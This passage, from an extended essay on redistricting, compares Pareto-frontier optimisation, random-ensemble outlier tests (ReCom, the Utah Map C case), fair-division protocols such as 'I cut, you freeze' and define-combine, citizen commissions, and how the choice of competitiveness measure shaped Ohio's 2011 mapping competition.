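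The frontier depends on how aims are measured as well as which aims are chosen. Buchanan notes that researchers have proposed dozens of compactness scores, and that an analyst can measure how many counties a plan divides, how many times it divides them, or how evenly. Swamy and colleagues measured competitiveness by the largest margin in any district, because programs that maximised the number of competitive districts often packed the remaining ones. Plan D packs its fifth district, which is unanimous. By the largest-margin measure, D is the least competitive of the four plans and U, where every margin is 20 points, is the most competitive. Plan P now dominates D, plan U dominates C, and the frontier contains only U and P.

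An analyst who presents a frontier as the set of reasonable options is claiming too much, because that claim is justified only for people who accept both the list of aims and the way the analyst measured them.

### The trouble with long lists

Adding every aim anyone cares about would answer Brill's objection, but it would make the frontier much less useful. Suppose a computer draws 1,000 plans whose scores on two criteria are unrelated, and ranks them by the first criterion. The plan in kth place is undominated only if it beats all k − 1 plans above it on the second criterion, which has a 1 in k chance. The expected number of undominated plans is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Extending the calculation gives about 29 plans for three criteria, 157 for five and 537 for eight. American districting has roughly eight customary and newer criteria, excluding contiguity. McCartan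 found similarly rapid growth in a simulation.

Real criteria are related, and when they tend to improve together, as compactness and whole counties may, fewer plans remain on the frontier. Even a long frontier can expose a bad plan. Amunson and colleagues cite Stephanopoulos's finding that most enacted plans are nowhere near it. But a commission cannot study hundreds of maps, so it will need minimums, weights or somebody's shortlist, and people will argue about aims again when choosing these.

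A long list of criteria also protects plans that most people would want to exclude. If one plan alone has the highest score on any criterion, no other plan can dominate it, however badly it does on the rest. *Callais* allows a state to pursue partisan advantage. If a legislature puts "seats for our party" on the list, at least one plan that maximises that party's seats must be on the frontier. To exclude it, people have to reject the criterion themselves, because a computer cannot make that decision for them.

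### Who picks from the menu

The body that chooses from the frontier can have a great deal of power. In the Wisconsin study, the competitive plan gave Republicans two of the eight seats. With the same votes, five of the six plans with very low asymmetry gave them four seats and the sixth gave them five. A Democratic majority could reasonably have defended choosing the competitive plan for its close races, and a Republican majority could reasonably have defended choosing the five-seat plan for its symmetry.

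The analyst has power too, because people can choose only from the plans they see. An analyst who found plan D and didn't disclose it would leave the three groups of voters in their cycle, and whoever set the order of the votes could again decide the winner. Less deliberate choices also matter. Amunson and colleagues, who used a frontier search in a lawsuit over Wisconsin's state legislative districts, had to decide which criteria were constraints, how often the search should accept a worse map in the hope of finding a better one later, and which map to develop next. They made compactness an objective as well as a constraint because the search would otherwise have let it fall to the lowest permitted level. Finally, they chose one map and suggested that mapmakers using the method should expect to finish their maps by hand.

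An open contest can limit this power. After the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down the old state legislative maps in December 2023, it received six proposed replacements, which anyone could score without examining the software behind them. The computed map did very well on partisan balance, but the map from the Democratic governor, Tony Evers, was more compact and split fewer counties. The challengers who submitted the computed map also supplied software that let the court's experts compare all the proposals on the same measures.

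The court never had to choose, because the Republican legislature adopted Evers's map, with almost every Democratic legislator opposed. Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of the Assembly, said that fairness was not his reason for supporting its districts. Among the challengers' proposals, he considered them "the most Republican-leaning". The new map removed most of the old one's Republican advantage.

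Amunson and colleagues think their map helped bring this about by showing Republicans what they might get from the court. They are describing their own side's work, and a court willing to replace the old maps would have put pressure on the legislature anyway. But the case suggests that a self-interested body can make a tolerable choice if it does not control the alternatives. Wisconsin's Republicans could choose the proposal that hurt them least, but they had to consider what the court would impose if they refused. A legislature that commissions the search, keeps the results private and then picks the winner does not face that constraint.

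## The case for comparing with random plans instead of seeking the best

Voters who suspect that their legislature has rigged a map need evidence that the rules it was supposed to follow cannot explain the map it chose, and they can have that without knowing which map would be best. Optimisation is poor at providing such evidence, because a real plan balances many aims and usually falls short of the best possible score on each. Iowa's enacted plan, for example, had 47 cut edges when 29 were possible, but that gap alone is not evidence of a gerrymander. In *Recombination*, DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019) give this difficulty as one reason optimisation had not become a significant part of redistricting reform.

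Many mathematicians who study redistricting have turned to sampling instead. A computer generates thousands of random plans, called an *ensemble*, using a method that follows the rules everyone accepts and is not designed to help either party. Every plan has the same voters and geography, so differences in the number of seats each party wins come only from where the lines go. If a legislature's plan gives one party more seats than nearly every plan in the ensemble, something other than the rules probably shaped it. People who want proportional seats and people who want competitive districts can both accept that finding without settling which of them is right.

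### How recombination draws a plan

Early samplers started with one plan and moved a single precinct at a time from one district to its neighbour. DeFord and colleagues tested this "flip" method on a square grid of 10,000 precincts, initially divided into ten vertical stripes. They gave one party 40% of the vote, in a band that ran either across the top of the grid or down the left side. One arrangement is the other turned on its side, so a good sampler should produce plans that give the party about the same number of seats in both. After a million steps, the flip method was still producing plans that mostly gave the party four seats in one arrangement and none in the other, because the plans had never moved far from the original stripes.

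Their alternative, *recombination* or ReCom, redraws two whole districts at once. It treats precincts as points and links any two that share a border. A *spanning tree* is a set of links that connects all the points without forming a loop, so removing any one link leaves exactly two connected pieces. The method works as follows:

1. Pick two neighbouring districts at random, favouring pairs with a long shared border, and merge them.
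2. Draw a random spanning tree of the merged area.
3. Look for a link whose removal would leave two pieces with equal populations, within the permitted tolerance. If there are several, pick one at random. If there are none, draw a new tree.
4. Remove the link. The two pieces are the new districts.
5. Repeat with another pair.

On the striped grid, 10,000 ReCom steps gave three, four or five seats for both arrangements. For a real state, tens of thousands of steps take between a few hours and a few days on an ordinary laptop.

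Nobody has proved that this is long enough. Anderson, Cannon and colleagues (2026) describe the number of steps that ReCom needs on real maps as an open question in *Census Dual Graphs*. In most settings, mathematicians do not know whether it can reach every possible plan. Researchers instead rely on checks, such as starting from several different plans and comparing the results. These checks are reassuring, but they cannot rule out that every run has missed a large group of plans.

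### The outlier test in Utah

In 2018 Utah voters passed Proposition 4, which banned plans that purposely or unduly favour a party and ranked the traditional criteria that mapmakers must follow. The legislature repealed it two years later. A state court struck down both the repeal and the congressional map that resulted from it. In October 2025 the legislature adopted a replacement, Map C.

The political scientist Jowei Chen, working for the challengers, generated 10,000 maps that followed Proposition 4's criteria and ignored politics. According to the *Ruling and Order* of Utah's Third Judicial District Court (2025), Map C was more Republican than over 99% of them. Republicans led in all four of its districts, by about 12 points in the closest.

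A map picked at random from the same pool would have had less than a 1% chance of being as Republican as Map C. An outlier test like this can show that something besides the listed rules influenced the map, but not whether it was partisanship or a legitimate aim that the ensemble left out. The plan with Iowa's minimum of 29 cut edges would also be an outlier, because it is unusually compact. So it mattered that the judge, Dianna Gibson, had other evidence. The legislature's consultant had drawn Map C by hand with precinct-level partisan data on the screen, and the map did not follow the ranked criteria as closely as it could have. Gibson blocked it on 10 November 2025.

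The legislature also had an ensemble. Its expert, Michael Barber, had programmed an algorithm to keep counties whole, but it did not count Salt Lake County as a county. Barber said this was intentional. Every plan must split Salt Lake County because it has more people than a congressional district. Many of Utah's Democrats live there, so an algorithm that can split it freely may produce quite different results from one that cannot. Gibson found that only Chen's ensemble complied with the ranked criteria. The two sides were now arguing about the correct reading of the rules instead of the ideal map, so a judge could consult the text of the rules.

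Even a perfect ensemble does not settle the legal question of whether a plan becomes unacceptable at the 90th percentile, the 95th or the 99th. The Supreme Court's majority in *Rucho* had seen ensemble evidence and thought it too hard for federal judges to decide, as DeFord and colleagues put it, "how much is too much".

### What a sampler favours

A sampler has a *target distribution* instead of an objective function. This is the probability it gives each plan in the long run. A very small state shows how much this can matter. It has eight equal precincts in two rows of four, and needs two districts of four precincts each. Party A gets 45% of the vote in the four precincts on the left, which are a city, and 70% in the four on the right, which are countryside. There are only four ways to draw the districts.

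| Plan | Cut edges | Spanning trees that produce it | Chance under ReCom | Chance if all plans are equally likely | Seats, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and countryside | 2 | 32 | 73% | 25% | 1–1 |
| Top row and bottom row | 4 | 4 | 9% | 25% | 2–0 |
| First pair of L-shapes | 4 | 4 | 9% | 25% | 2–0 |
| Second pair of L-shapes | 4 | 4 | 9% | 25% | 2–0 |

The third column explains the fourth. The number of trees that produce a plan is the product of the two districts' spanning tree counts and the number of links between the districts. A two-by-two block has four spanning trees, because its four links form a loop and removing any one of them leaves a spanning tree. A row or an L-shape has only one. The first plan therefore gets 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 trees, and each of the others gets 1 × 1 × 4 = 4.

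The typical result is one seat each under ReCom, but two seats for party A if all plans are equally likely. Both samplers are neutral in the sense that neither uses vote data.

On larger maps, ReCom strongly favours compact plans. DeFord and colleagues compared two ways of halving a grid of 2,500 squares, one tidy and one with long, winding districts. A ReCom step was over 10^900 times more likely to choose the tidy one. They reasonably consider this an advantage, because there are so many more ways to draw a winding line than a straight one that a sample giving every plan an equal chance would consist almost entirely of absurd districts. Most states also ask for compactness, but they rarely say how much, so anyone who uses ReCom is applying a degree of compactness that no legislature has voted on.

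Sampling is also closer to optimising than it looks. Suppose a sampler weights each plan by x to the power of its number of cut edges, where x is between 0 and 1. If x is 1, all plans are equally likely. If x is a half, each extra cut edge halves a plan's chances, and the city-and-countryside plan comes up 57% of the time. As x approaches 0, the sampler returns almost only the plans with the fewest cut edges, which are the plans Becker and Solomon's optimiser searched for.

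This objection weakens the outlier test less than it weakens the idea of a typical plan. In the small state, the 2–0 result comes up in 27% of ReCom's draws and in 75% of draws when every plan is equally likely to be drawn, so it would not look extreme under either sampler.

### How much the settings matter

Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025), in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, measured the effects of changing ReCom's settings. They built 315 ensembles of 20,000 plans each, covering the congressional districts and both state legislative chambers of seven states. They varied the population tolerance, how the program picks pairs of districts and draws trees, and how strongly it avoids crossing county lines.

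The starting plan made little difference. Across five runs of the standard version, each from a different start, the share of plans below any given score never differed by more than 2.6 percentage points. Changing the population tolerance for congressional districts from 1% to 0.5% or 1.5% also had virtually no effect on any score.

The county setting mattered more. Switching from no protection for counties to the strongest setting changed the average number of Democratic seats by as much as 0.74 (in North Carolina's 120-seat lower house). In Wisconsin's 99-seat lower house, it changed the number of competitive districts by almost three. Changing how the program picks pairs and draws trees reduced the average number of majority-Black districts by as much as 0.44 (in New York's lower house). The partisan effects helped Democrats in some places and hurt them in others, so no standard correction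 would remove them. An unscrupulous expert could try every setting for one state and report the most useful result.

These shifts are too small to make a severe gerrymander look normal. *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* (Esmaeili, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier ensemble for North Carolina's 13 congressional seats, in which 95% of plans gave Democrats between six and nine seats. The enacted plan gave them four in 2012, which would still look unusual if the average moved by half a seat. But a plan one seat away from the average might look suspicious in one ensemble and ordinary in another, so a court should see several ensembles before relying on so small a gap.

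### When the middle of an ensemble becomes a standard

Alabama wanted to rely on that kind of gap. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Black voters argued that its congressional plan diluted their votes. The state replied that challengers should have to sample millions of maps drawn without racial data and show that the enacted plan had fewer majority-minority districts than the median map. Computational redistricting experts filed a brief against this proposal. They supported the challengers, but they included DeFord and Becker, who had helped develop and explain these methods and had no obvious reason to understate what sampling can do.

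They objected that there is no single median map. An algorithm's designer has to weight some plans more heavily than others, and different weights produce different medians, even when the ensembles "broadly agree about what constitutes an extreme outlier". Specialists had not agreed on the best method, and each legal criterion can be coded in several ways.

Leaving out a rule can do far more damage than choosing the wrong setting. The brief compares two computer-drawn maps of Minnesota. The algorithm that took account of county lines split two counties, while the one that ignored them split 26 and produced a slightly more compact map. The experts expected an algorithm without racial data to cut through Black neighbourhoods in the same way. The Supreme Court rejected Alabama's proposal.

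The experts thought sampling was most useful for testing an excuse. Suppose a state says that it never looked at party data, and that its map favours one party only because of where people live. Challengers can build an ensemble from the criteria the state says it used. If the map is still an extreme outlier, the excuse is hard to believe. The objection about target distributions is much weaker here, because the state chose the rules. Since *Callais*, however, a state facing a claim under federal law can admit that it wanted a partisan advantage. The test is now most valuable under state laws like Utah's that forbid such an advantage.

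### Typical plans can be unfair

In the state with 100 voters, most plans in an ensemble with simple shapes would produce 5–0 results. Plan P, which produces proportional seats, would be an extreme outlier in favour of party B. A court that rejected every outlier would reject the plan many people consider fairest.

*Some votes are more equal than others* (Schoof, 2026) separates the two things that can make seats differ from votes. The geographic effect is the difference between a party's proportional share of House seats and its seats under a typical computer-drawn map, based on the presidential votes of 2016 and 2020. It arises because a party with a majority usually wins more than its share of single-member districts, and because Democrats cluster in cities. The drawing effect is the difference between the typical map and the enacted one. For the maps in use in November 2026, it was 22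 seats towards Republicans and 12 towards Democrats, a net Republican gain of ten.

A defender of ensembles would say the second number is the one that matters, since legislators are responsible for the lines they draw and not for where people live. That is reasonable if the question is whether somebody cheated. It is less persuasive to a voter who thinks a state should correct for geography, as the mapmakers in *Gaffney* tried to do, because that voter objects to the typical map too.

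The typical map also reflects the rules the modeller copied from each state. Schoof's simulated maps for Arizona and Colorado favour competitive districts, which requires voting data. Those for New Mexico preserve the cores of the state's recent districts, which pulls the measured drawing effect towards zero. If a state's last map was a gerrymander, preserving its districts can carry the gerrymander into the baseline.

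### Choosing the most central map

Esmaeili and colleagues want to use an ensemble to choose a map as well as to test one. They doubt that anyone can justify optimising one desirable property over the others, so they propose adopting the most typical map, which has the smallest average distance from all the rest. They measure the distance between two maps by counting the pairs of precincts that one map puts in the same district and the other separates. If members of a committee each voted for a map, the same method would pick the one closest to their votes overall.

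The idea has some of the appeal of Vickrey's mechanical procedure, because it uses no election results and would be hard to steer towards a particular suburb. It can also be used to test existing maps. Esmaeili and colleagues sampled 200,000 plans for North Carolina and found that the state's enacted maps from 2011 and 2016, both widely considered gerrymanders, were further from the centre than at least 99% of them. A map drawn by retired judges was much closer to the centre.

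But choosing the most central map is optimisation, with average distance as the objective. Sampling alone could not find that map, because few of the random plans were near the centre and the closest ones from different runs were visibly different. The researchers had to use hill climbing, starting from the closest plan and running ReCom again, accepting only steps that brought it closer to the centre.

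The centre also depends on the target distribution. In the state with eight precincts, the distances from any plan to the other three add up to 40, so if all four plans are equally likely, all four are equally central. Under ReCom, the city-and-countryside plan has an average distance of 3.6 pairs, while each of the others averages at least 11. It is the most central plan because ReCom draws plans with compact districts more often, so people who object to compactness as an aim have no reason to accept centrality under ReCom as a substitute.

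### The same walk with a goal

Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues (2020), in *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts*, turned ReCom into an optimiser by adding one instruction and leaving the individual steps unchanged. The program takes a small number of random steps, usually about ten, then returns to the best plan from those steps and starts again from there. The search for Iowa's Pareto frontier used a version of this method with two aims.

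They tested it on Louisiana's 105-seat House of Representatives, looking for plans with as many majority-Black districts as possible. Ten ordinary ReCom runs of 100,000 steps each reached maximums of between 18 and 21 such districts. Short bursts of the same total length reached up to 33.

The state's enacted plan had 28. An ordinary ensemble averaged about 13 and never reached that number, so anyone who took it as a guide to what was possible would have concluded that Louisiana's own map could not exist. The enacted plan was also an extreme outlier, but that does not make it a gerrymander. Louisiana had to comply with the Voting Rights Act, and the ensemble took no account of race. (Since *Callais*, challengers have less use for such a search, because it relies on racial data.)

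A legislature could replace "majority-Black districts" with "seats for our party" and run the same program. Cannon and colleagues acknowledge this, but are confident that an outlier test would catch the resulting extreme plans. It probably would catch the most extreme ones, but if a court rejects only plans beyond the 95th percentile, a legislature can look for the plan that helps it most within that limit. The outlier test then becomes one more constraint, and the party in power still chooses the objective. Even so, such a limit would have ruled out Map C.

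After blocking Map C, Gibson still needed a map for the 2026 election. Thousands of the maps in Chen's ensemble were unremarkable, which was no reason to prefer any one of them. The challengers offered two maps and, according to Deseret News (2025), described the one that Gibson adopted as "derived from an ensemble of 10,000 maps". An expert had then adjusted both by hand, without partisan data. Gibson chose the one that better satisfied Proposition 4's criteria, using the ranking that voters had approved in 2018. Rob Axson, the chair of Utah's Republican Party, complained that the state had ended up with a "map of activists who are not accountable to Utahns". He was objecting to who had chosen the map, and comparing it with an ensemble could not resolve that objection.

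## The case for a fair procedure in place of an agreed aim

The chair of Utah's Republican Party objected to who had chosen the state's map. A state could meet that kind of objection by settling in advance how it will choose. Two parties that want different maps might still agree that taking turns, or handing the job to a group of citizens, is fair. Fromer (2005), in *An Exercise in Line-Drawing*, argues for this approach because "no one can agree on what is 'fair'" in a map. In Texas in 2001, the Democrat who chaired the state House's redistricting committee reportedly promised a fair plan, then explained that it would put a top Democrat's district first, the chair's own second and those of good friends third.

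The philosopher Stuart Hampshire (1996) made the general case in a pair of lectures, *Justice Is Conflict*. He argued that people will always disagree about matters such as how to distribute wealth, but that nearly every society accepts that a fair decision requires hearing the other side. He compared Pushkin, who died in a duel, with Marlowe, who died in a pub brawl. People have always seen a difference between such deaths, because a duel gives both sides an equal chance under known rules.

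Hampshire admitted that people also dispute the details of procedures. His principle counts against a majority that draws a map without listening to anyone, but a state cannot use it to choose among a court, a commission and a game between the parties.

### What cutting a cake guarantees

The best-known fair procedure is for one person to cut a cake and the other to choose a piece. The cutter can make two pieces that they value equally, and the chooser can take the one they prefer, so each gets at least half the cake by their own estimation. They don't have to agree about what makes a slice good. For example, one may want the icing and the other the fruit.

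Two people dividing a cake have to agree that each should get at least half. John Rawls therefore treated cake-cutting as *perfect procedural justice*, in which people know what a fair result is and have a procedure that guarantees it. A criminal trial is *imperfect*, because everyone wants it to convict only the guilty but no set of rules always succeeds. *Pure procedural justice* has no standard for the result apart from the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of tossing a coin to decide who starts a game. Neither team deserves to start, so the result is fair if the toss was fair.

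If people have no shared idea of a fair map, they can use only a pure procedure, because other kinds of procedure need a standard for judging results. A state could toss a coin for the right to draw the whole map, but the losing party might then face the worst gerrymander the winner could find. Most people would reject that, so they must have some views about results, even if they can't agree on which result is best.

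Designers of districting procedures have mostly borrowed from cake-cutting. In a method by Landau, Reid and Yershov, an independent person divides the state in two and each party draws the districts on one side. With good play, each party wins at least the average of its best and worst possible results for that dividing line. Landau and Su (2014), in *Fair Division and Redistricting*, explain that such methods balance competing interests instead of looking for unbiased mapmakers. But districts differ from cake because two people with different tastes can both get what they consider more than half of a cake, whereas every seat one party gains is lost by the other.

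### I cut, you freeze

Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017), in *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes*, removed the independent person. In their procedure, "I cut, you freeze", the parties take turns:

1. The first party draws a complete plan.
2. The second party chooses one district to freeze, which makes it final.
3. The second party redraws all the other districts and passes the plan back.
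4. The first party freezes one of the redrawn districts and redraws the rest. The parties continue until every district is final.

Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent chooses which of those it draws to keep. In the state with 100 voters, party A has 60 supporters and party B has 40. If A draws first and both parties play well, the procedure could go as follows.

| Round | Party drawing | A's votes in each 20-voter district | District the other party freezes | Winner |
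|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | A |
| 2 | B | 20, 20, 4, 4 | 20 | A |
| 3 | A | 14, 14, 0 | 0 | B |
| 4 | B | 20, 8 | 20 | A |
| 5 | A | 8 | 8 | B |

In round 1, A makes all the districts identical, so B has to give A a seat whichever district it freezes. In round 2, B fills two districts entirely with A's supporters. When A freezes one of them, it wins a seat but uses up 20 supporters, which gives B a majority of the remaining voters, 32 to 28. A ends up with three seats and B with two. Drawing the map alone, A could have won all five seats, and B could have won three.

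Drawing first can affect the result. If B draws first, its 40% is exactly the threshold for a second seat under Pegden and colleagues' formula, so A would win three or four seats, depending on which party gets tied districts.

Their main theorem gives the result for a large number of districts. If a party has a fraction α of the voters, its share of the seats approaches:

- 2α² if α is at most 1/2
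- 1 − 2(1 − α)² if α is more than 1/2

A party with 40% of the voters therefore wins about 32% of the seats, and one with 60% wins about 68%. With any number of districts, a party needs at least half the voters to win more than half the seats. By contrast, a party that draws the map alone can win a share of the seats up to twice its share of the vote, so 40% of the voters could give it 80% of the seats.

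The theorem assumes that both parties know how everyone will vote, play perfectly, and need only a bare majority to hold a district. It also assumes that any group of voters can form a district, wherever they live. This last assumption is the least realistic. Democrats and Republicans are often neighbours, so nobody could draw the unanimous districts in the table for a real state. If A's supporters outnumber B's in every neighbourhood, A wins every seat under any rules. Pegden and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect the exact formula to fail in practice, but they think the procedure would still produce reasonable results and give neither party much advantage from going first.

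A second theorem does allow for geography. In a state with n districts, given any group of people as large as one district, either party can ensure that no district contains more than 2/√n of the group. That limit is half the group in a state with 16 districts and a third in a state with 36. This makes it hard for a party to pack a particular population into one district, but it also lets either party break up a community that wants to stay together.

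### Define and combine

*A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering* (Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca, 2023) proposes a two-step procedure for drawing a state's N districts. One party (the definer) divides the state into 2N equal subdistricts. The other party (the combiner) then joins neighbouring subdistricts in pairs to make the final map.

They illustrate this with a simplified Iowa of 30 equal precincts and five districts, where each party has half the vote. Either party could win four seats by drawing the map alone. Under define–combine, the definer can choose among 7,713 sets of ten subdistricts, and the combiner then has between two and 20 ways to pair them. If both parties use their best strategies, the definer wins three seats and the combiner two, whichever party goes first.

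The rules produce a moderate result without either party having to care about fairness. The combiner looks for the pairing that gives it the most seats, and the definer, anticipating this, looks for the subdistricts that will leave it with the most seats after the pairing. Both are optimising, with directly opposed objective functions. Define–combine works because politicians can foresee its results, whereas Vickrey's mechanical procedure depended on politicians being unable to foresee its results.

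To test the procedure on real geography, Palmer and colleagues used the short-burst method that had found so many majority-Black districts in Louisiana. For each set of subdistricts, they ran a second search for the combiner's best reply. They covered every state with at least two congressional districts, 429 seats in all, using votes from the 2020 presidential election.

| Who controls the map in every state | Seats Democrats win |
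|---|---|
| Democrats alone | 334 |
| Republicans alone | 137 |
| Democrats define, Republicans combine | 249 |
| Republicans define, Democrats combine | 211 |

When one party draws the maps alone, changing which party does so moves 197 seats. Under define–combine, changing which party goes first moves 46 seats, counted state by state because going second is better in some states. The searches behind these figures might have missed the most extreme maps, but the researchers found the same pattern on small grids where they could check every plan.

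The 197-seat swing is an unusually extreme baseline, because the simulated mapmakers had fewer constraints than real ones and accepted even the narrowest wins. The plans that states adopted after the 2020 census are a better comparison. Define–combine came closer to proportional seats than plans from legislatures and politicians' commissions, but performed about as well as or slightly worse than plans from independent commissions and courts. The procedure is therefore most useful where the parties don't trust anyone to be neutral. A state court could also order the parties to use it after striking down a map, without choosing a measure of fairness.

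### Citizen commissions

California, Arizona, Michigan and Colorado give the job of drawing electoral districts to commissions of citizens who are not politicians. Commissioners ask for public comments and have to settle the trade-offs among themselves, which is close to the argumentative planning that Rittel and Webber wanted. *Bolstering Faith with Facts*, an article in the *California Law Review*, identifies the members' neutrality as the commissions' weak point. In Arizona and California, public confidence fell when people learned of commissioners' links to parties, even remote ones.

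The article suggests testing the commission's map against an ensemble instead of searching harder for commissioners without political ties. Commissions could also use algorithms to teach new members how districting works, find maps that score well on neutral criteria, and reveal conflicts between criteria while there is still time to consult the public. They could even use an algorithm to produce a backup plan in case members fail to agree, but this needs care because a side that likes the backup plan has a reason to stall.

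The best evidence on how commissions perform comes from *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (McCartan, Kenny and colleagues, 2024). They modelled each state's process as a game in which some players propose maps and others can veto or challenge them, and calculated how far one party could shift the result in its favour. They then compared states that changed their rules between the 2010 and 2020 rounds with states that did not, using simulated plans to adjust for changes in where voters live. Replacing a legislature under one party's control with an independent commission reduced partisan advantage by about half a seat per state and raised the share of competitive seats from 25% to 38%.

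Half a seat is a substantial effect, since a congressional gerrymander usually gains less than one or two seats in a state. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about zero to one seat for a reform as strong as Michigan's.

The design of a commission matters a great deal. Michigan's commission draws the map, and no party can veto it. New York's commission failed to agree on a plan in the 2020 round, so the legislature adopted a map, which the state's highest court struck down. A court-appointed expert drew the map for the 2022 election. In December 2023, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *How politicians can draw fairer election districts*, a court set that map aside and told the commission to try again. Virginia's commission, which had equal numbers from each party, also deadlocked.

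McCartan and colleagues estimate that Democrats would gain 22 seats on average if every state had a commission like Michigan's. But Kenny and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, found that gerrymandering after 2020 gave Republicans only about two extra seats nationally. If the commissions merely removed gerrymanders, the gain should be close to two. The 22-seat estimate is extrapolated to the whole country from the few states that changed their rules, so it is less reliable than the estimate for a single state.

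Even an excellent commission can choose only among the maps that geography allows. In *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025) counted the seats with an expected margin of under five points. The maps that states enacted after the 2020 census had 34, while maps drawn without regard to party would have had about 50. Commissions could recover some of that difference. But similar neutral maps would have had about 67 a decade earlier, and no mapmaker can restore the 17 lost as cities became more Democratic and the countryside more Republican. Jasny and colleagues suggest that restoring that competition may require proportional representation or multi-member districts.

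### People without a turn

A game between two parties protects only what those parties want. In the example of "I cut, you freeze", the seats match the votes, but three of the five districts are unanimous and none is competitive. Voters who want close elections, independents and supporters of third parties have no turn in which to object.

Parties that want only to win seats also don't care where they win them. Ko, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *All Politics is Local*, imagine a North Carolina in which one party cares about rising sea levels and the other does not. A map could give the first party a fair number of seats, all of them in the mountains, and leave its coastal supporters with nobody to speak for them. Ko and colleagues say that a group of voters has a justified complaint if it could form the majority of a lawful district but its members are all outvoted in their present ones.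 They found real maps with few or no such groups, with little loss of compactness or fairness in seat shares, but parties playing either game would have no particular reason to look for these maps.

Palmer and colleagues tried to protect minority voters by drawing four majority-Black districts in Georgia before the game began. In ten simulations of define–combine for the other ten seats, who went first never changed the result by more than one seat, while one-party control produced differences of three to six. But someone outside the game had to decide that the four districts were necessary, and since *Callais* a state would find it much harder to justify drawing them. Palmer also told BU Today, in *Can Algorithms Lick Politicians' Gerrymandering?*, that the procedure "could draw some really ugly-looking districts".

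Fromer would let many members of the public take part. They could rank the possible plans and combine their rankings, or take turns eliminating the plan they like least until one remains. Combining rankings runs into Arrow's theorem, and elimination can depend heavily on the order of turns. The three groups of voters described earlier ranked the plans U, P, C; P, C, U; and C, U, P. If the first group eliminates a plan and the second group follows, P survives. If the second group starts and the third follows, C survives, and if the third starts and the first follows, U survives. A lottery for the order would be fair to the groups, but Fromer's approach also needs a rule for who may take part. (Ohio's public competition admitted anyone with a plan, but needed a formula to pick the winner.)

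### How much agreement a procedure needs

Supporters of these procedures usually defend them by their results. Pegden and colleagues prove theorems about seat shares, and Palmer and colleagues report several measures of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers judge a procedure largely by the outcomes it tends to produce. People who disagree about aims can therefore disagree about which procedure to adopt for the same reasons.

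Pegden and colleagues also considered "I cut, I freeze", in which each party redraws the unfinished part of the state and then freezes a district of its own. If geography is no obstacle, a party with 40% of the voters can win about 40% of the seats under this procedure, compared with 32% under "I cut, you freeze". They still preferred "I cut, you freeze" because "I cut, I freeze" lets each party pack its opponents and protect its incumbents. Someone who cares most about proportional seats could reasonably choose "I cut, I freeze" instead.

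But people can share a reason to reject one-party control without agreeing on what should replace it. Define–combine beats one-party control on every measure of fairness that Palmer and colleagues tried, though they do not say which measure is best. Supporters of different measures can therefore all prefer it to letting the majority draw the map, just as people with different weights can all reject a dominated plan. This requires much less agreement than writing an objective function would. Choosing between define–combine and a good commission is harder, because neither is clearly better on every measure.

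People may also value a procedure for how it treats them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological studies in which people often cared more about whether an institution treated them fairly than about how they fared. Those studies are more relevant to a resident who speaks at a commission's hearing than to a party leader counting seats.

A party leader who controls the district map may see no reason to share that control. Hampshire thought that everyone has a reason to hear the other side, because everyone weighs arguments for and against in their own mind. Ceva, in *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?*, replies that Hampshire failed to give the principle a universal foundation. A leader can weigh the arguments carefully in private and still refuse to give opponents a hearing. Palmer and colleagues concede that parties will almost always oppose giving up power. A party has more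 reason to accept a shared procedure when it does not know who will control the next redistricting, or when a court is about to take the map away from it.

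## Whether the choice of measure decides the winner

Parties that agree on a procedure, or even on a list of aims, still have to decide how to tell which of two plans is better. A law can call for "competitive" or "fair" districts, but anyone comparing maps needs a formula to measure those qualities. The choice of formula has made a large difference in Ohio, Missouri and Utah, sometimes in ways that the people who chose it did not expect. Parties therefore have a reason not to leave that choice to experts.

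### Ohio's mapping competition

Reformers in Ohio twice asked voters to change how the state draws its districts. A 2005 initiative would have required a commission to adopt the plan that scored highest on a competitiveness formula, and a 2012 initiative would have had a commission of citizens draw the districts. Voters rejected both. In 2011, reform groups tried out a formula in a competition that was open to anyone but had no legal force. The organisers scored each plan on four criteria (whole counties, compactness, competitiveness and fairness between the parties) and added up the scores.

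Altman and McDonald (2017) compared the public's entries with the plans that the legislature had passed. The public's plans (68 in the study's text, 63 in its tables) averaged 159.9 points and the best scored 222.6, while the legislature's scored about 54. Higher-scoring plans tended to give Democrats more seats, although a Republican legislator drew the winning plan. Republicans controlled Ohio's legislature and had drawn its plans, so almost any plan that treated the parties more evenly would have given Democrats more seats. But Ohio's Republicans could also see that they would lose seats under the formula, whatever they thought of its four criteria.

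The competitiveness scores are harder to interpret. The legislature's plans did far worse than the public's on the organisers' measure, with 11 points against an average of 24, but they did better on Altman and McDonald's own measure, with 9 against 6.3. Both measures were meant to capture the same criterion, but they used different election results to predict how each district would vote and different cut-offs for how close a district had to be to count as competitive.

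An invented example shows how cut-offs alone could decide which plan wins. One plan has nine districts that party A expects to win by 54% to 46%, and another has six that it expects to win by 51% to 49%. All the other districts are safe. Counting the districts between 45% and 55% gives the first plan 9 and the second plan 6. If a district instead earns four points for being within two percentage points of an even split, and one point for being only within five, the first plan still gets 9 but the second gets 24.

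The choice of elections can have a similar effect. Barack Obama carried Ohio in 2008 and a Republican won the governorship in 2010, so a district that looks even in the 2008 results may lean Republican in the 2010 results.

Later elections give some reason to prefer the organisers' verdict. Republicans won the same 12 of Ohio's 16 seats in every election from 2012 to 2020, which most people would not expect of an unusually competitive map. But nobody had that evidence in 2011, when the two measures disagreed.

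The legislature's plans would have lost overall however the disagreement was settled. Even with a 23-point lead on competitiveness, the full range of that score, they would have trailed the average public plan by about 70 points. A change of measure is much more likely to decide which plan wins when both are good than when one is good and the other is bad.

### Weights that nobody announced

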